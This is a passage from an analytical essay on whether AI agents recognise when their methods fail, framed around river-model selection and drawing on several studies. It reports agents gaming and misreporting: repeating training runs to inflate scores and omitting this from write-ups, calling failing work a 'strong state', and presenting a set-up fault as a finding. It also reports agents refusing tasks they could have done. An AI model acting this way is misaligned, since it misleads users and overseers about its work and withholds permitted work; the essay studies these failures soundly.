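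The questions in these benchmarks are usually flawed themselves, for example because a fact is missing. A request for the flow of a dry river is answerable, and a different model might give a good estimate. An agent could therefore learn to refuse every question with a missing fact and still use an unsuitable river model whenever the request looks complete.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closer to that situation, because the tasks have answers but the models often fail to find them. Language models decided whether to accept each contract in a series, and could see how their earlier attempts had gone. Although half of those attempts had failed, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Many large models accepted the ninth contract far less often than the first, and some, notably GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, made much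 more profit as a result. But they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. An agent that behaved this way with river basins would turn down more of them, including many it could have modelled well.

### Changing the method

Instead of declining a task, an agent could try another method, but it would first have to doubt its current one. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, describes a run in which the agent was trying to improve how a learning system reuses its past experience. The agent said its work was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. This run was an extreme case, but milder versions appeared in many others. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or too little training rather than the approach, and kept tuning something that did not work.

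Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found related habits when it tested models on its own work. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. The models received about the same background as a new employee, but had one attempt per task and no human help.

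In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of the six models in the November round met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Both habits would matter in model selection. An agent that keeps its first workable model doesn't compare it with others, so it can't discover that another would have done better. An agent that prefers its own output might keep a model it has built even when an established one performs better. Epoch's tasks did not involve applying a method in a new place, so the link between these habits and regret is an inference.

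Agents may not always prefer their own work. In a smaller, 25-task part of their study, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini estimate each other's chances of success as well as their own. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's 19 points higher than its own. GPT had solved more of the study's 100 tasks, so part of both differences was justified.

### Telling the user

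An agent can know that a result is unreliable and still not say so clearly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15% of that technique's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

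Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. AutoML has the same problem when it selects the best of many noisy scores, but these agents' working notes show that they knew the repeats would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate. A user who read only the write-ups would not have learned that the agents knew the repeats inflated their scores.

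In other cases, the agent misleads the user because it has misunderstood the problem. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other language models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its set-up. A hydrological agent could similarly report that a basin is unpredictable when the agent has merely chosen an unsuitable model.

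Agents sometimes warn users adequately about the limits of their methods. In a child-welfare response that Zhang and Coston reproduce, GPT-6 Astra wrote code that trained a model on all the records, but explained that the model's predictions described risk under past screening practices, not risk without services. That warning is specific enough to alert users to the failure.

A caveat below an AI agent's results may not lead many experts to replace the method, because they may defer heavily to the agent. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had randomly assigned preferences about how to do the analysis. The experts followed those preferences in 86% of choices, including which outcome to measure and which population to study.

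### Is an agent just another selector?

An agent that chooses its next step using a score from the calibration region resembles an ordinary selector. The agents in *HydroAgent* adjusted a river model to raise its NSE, so they would not have recognised a set of parameters as better for another climate if it scored the same. Reasoning does not add information that the score lacks, and a more capable agent may even find misleading high scores faster, as the repeated training runs suggest.

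The resemblance is weaker when an agent can use more than the validation score. It could learn from a public register or a news report about new wells, which checks on the inputs miss. It could also run a simple reference model alongside the chosen one, hold out whole regions before choosing, or ask the user for a few recent flow measurements. A program that only ranks validation scores can do none of this unless someone has built it in.

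Zhang and Coston provide the best evidence that a written request can supply information that a score leaves out. When the request explained the intervention and how people would use the predictions, the newer models handled the problem in nearly every response, while results for the earlier models were mixed. When the request also named the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses were right. So the newer models could mostly apply the remedy without being told what it was, as long as the request described the situation.

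There is much less evidence that agents look beyond the score without prompting. The newer models sometimes work out from a brief description that the records do not match the target, succeeding 78% of the time in employment and 23% in child welfare. The *HydroMind* agent that discarded a result because its training and validation years overlapped was following a written research procedure. That study also included a question about basins not used in training, so the task itself called for held-out basins.

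None of these studies shows an agent deciding on its own to hold out a whole region because the target region was a different one, or asking for measurements from the target region before choosing a method. Some designs made this unlikely, since Epoch's agents had no human help and Zhang and Coston's requests were for code.

No experiment described here directly measures whether an agent recognises that its method does not transfer to new conditions. The coding studies measure whether agents foresee failure on a task, the abstention studies measure whether models notice a missing fact, and Zhang and Coston measure whether code fits the intended question. An agent could do well on all three and still trust a river model in a climate where it does not work.

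### How much to expect from agents

A sceptic can point out that the failures persist even when the agent has the relevant information. More knowledge about a dry basin would not have helped the models that described a problem and then wrote code that ignored it, or the agents that had already identified their repeated runs as misleading. Better reasoning may not fix this if training rewards agents for delivering a finished answer. The most successful remedies also apply to a known kind of problem, such as a missing fact in a question, and no training set can cover every way a new region might differ. If an agent learned its caution from familiar cases, that caution may fail along with the method it is supposed to check.

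The case for optimism is that behaviour changed readily. Hathidara's small model learned to predict many of its failures from only the outcomes of its own attempts, and hydrologists could supply similar outcomes by treating gauged basins as ungauged. Gu and colleagues nearly eliminated one gap between noticing and acting by making the model commit to a verdict first. Newer models also did much better than earlier ones in two of Zhang and Coston's three settings, without special training for the task. Many of the worst results on self-prediction come from models that newer releases have replaced.

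The evidence suggests that agents often miss the limits of their methods by default but can recognise them once someone describes the target and how people will use the result. Without a hint, even the newest models that Zhang and Coston tested handled the healthcare problem in only 2% of responses. A user who asks an agent for a river model can therefore improve the odds of getting a suitable one by stating which basin it is for, how its climate differs from the calibration basins and what decision depends on the flow. But this advice is based on an analogy with prediction code, and the user has to know that the basin is different.
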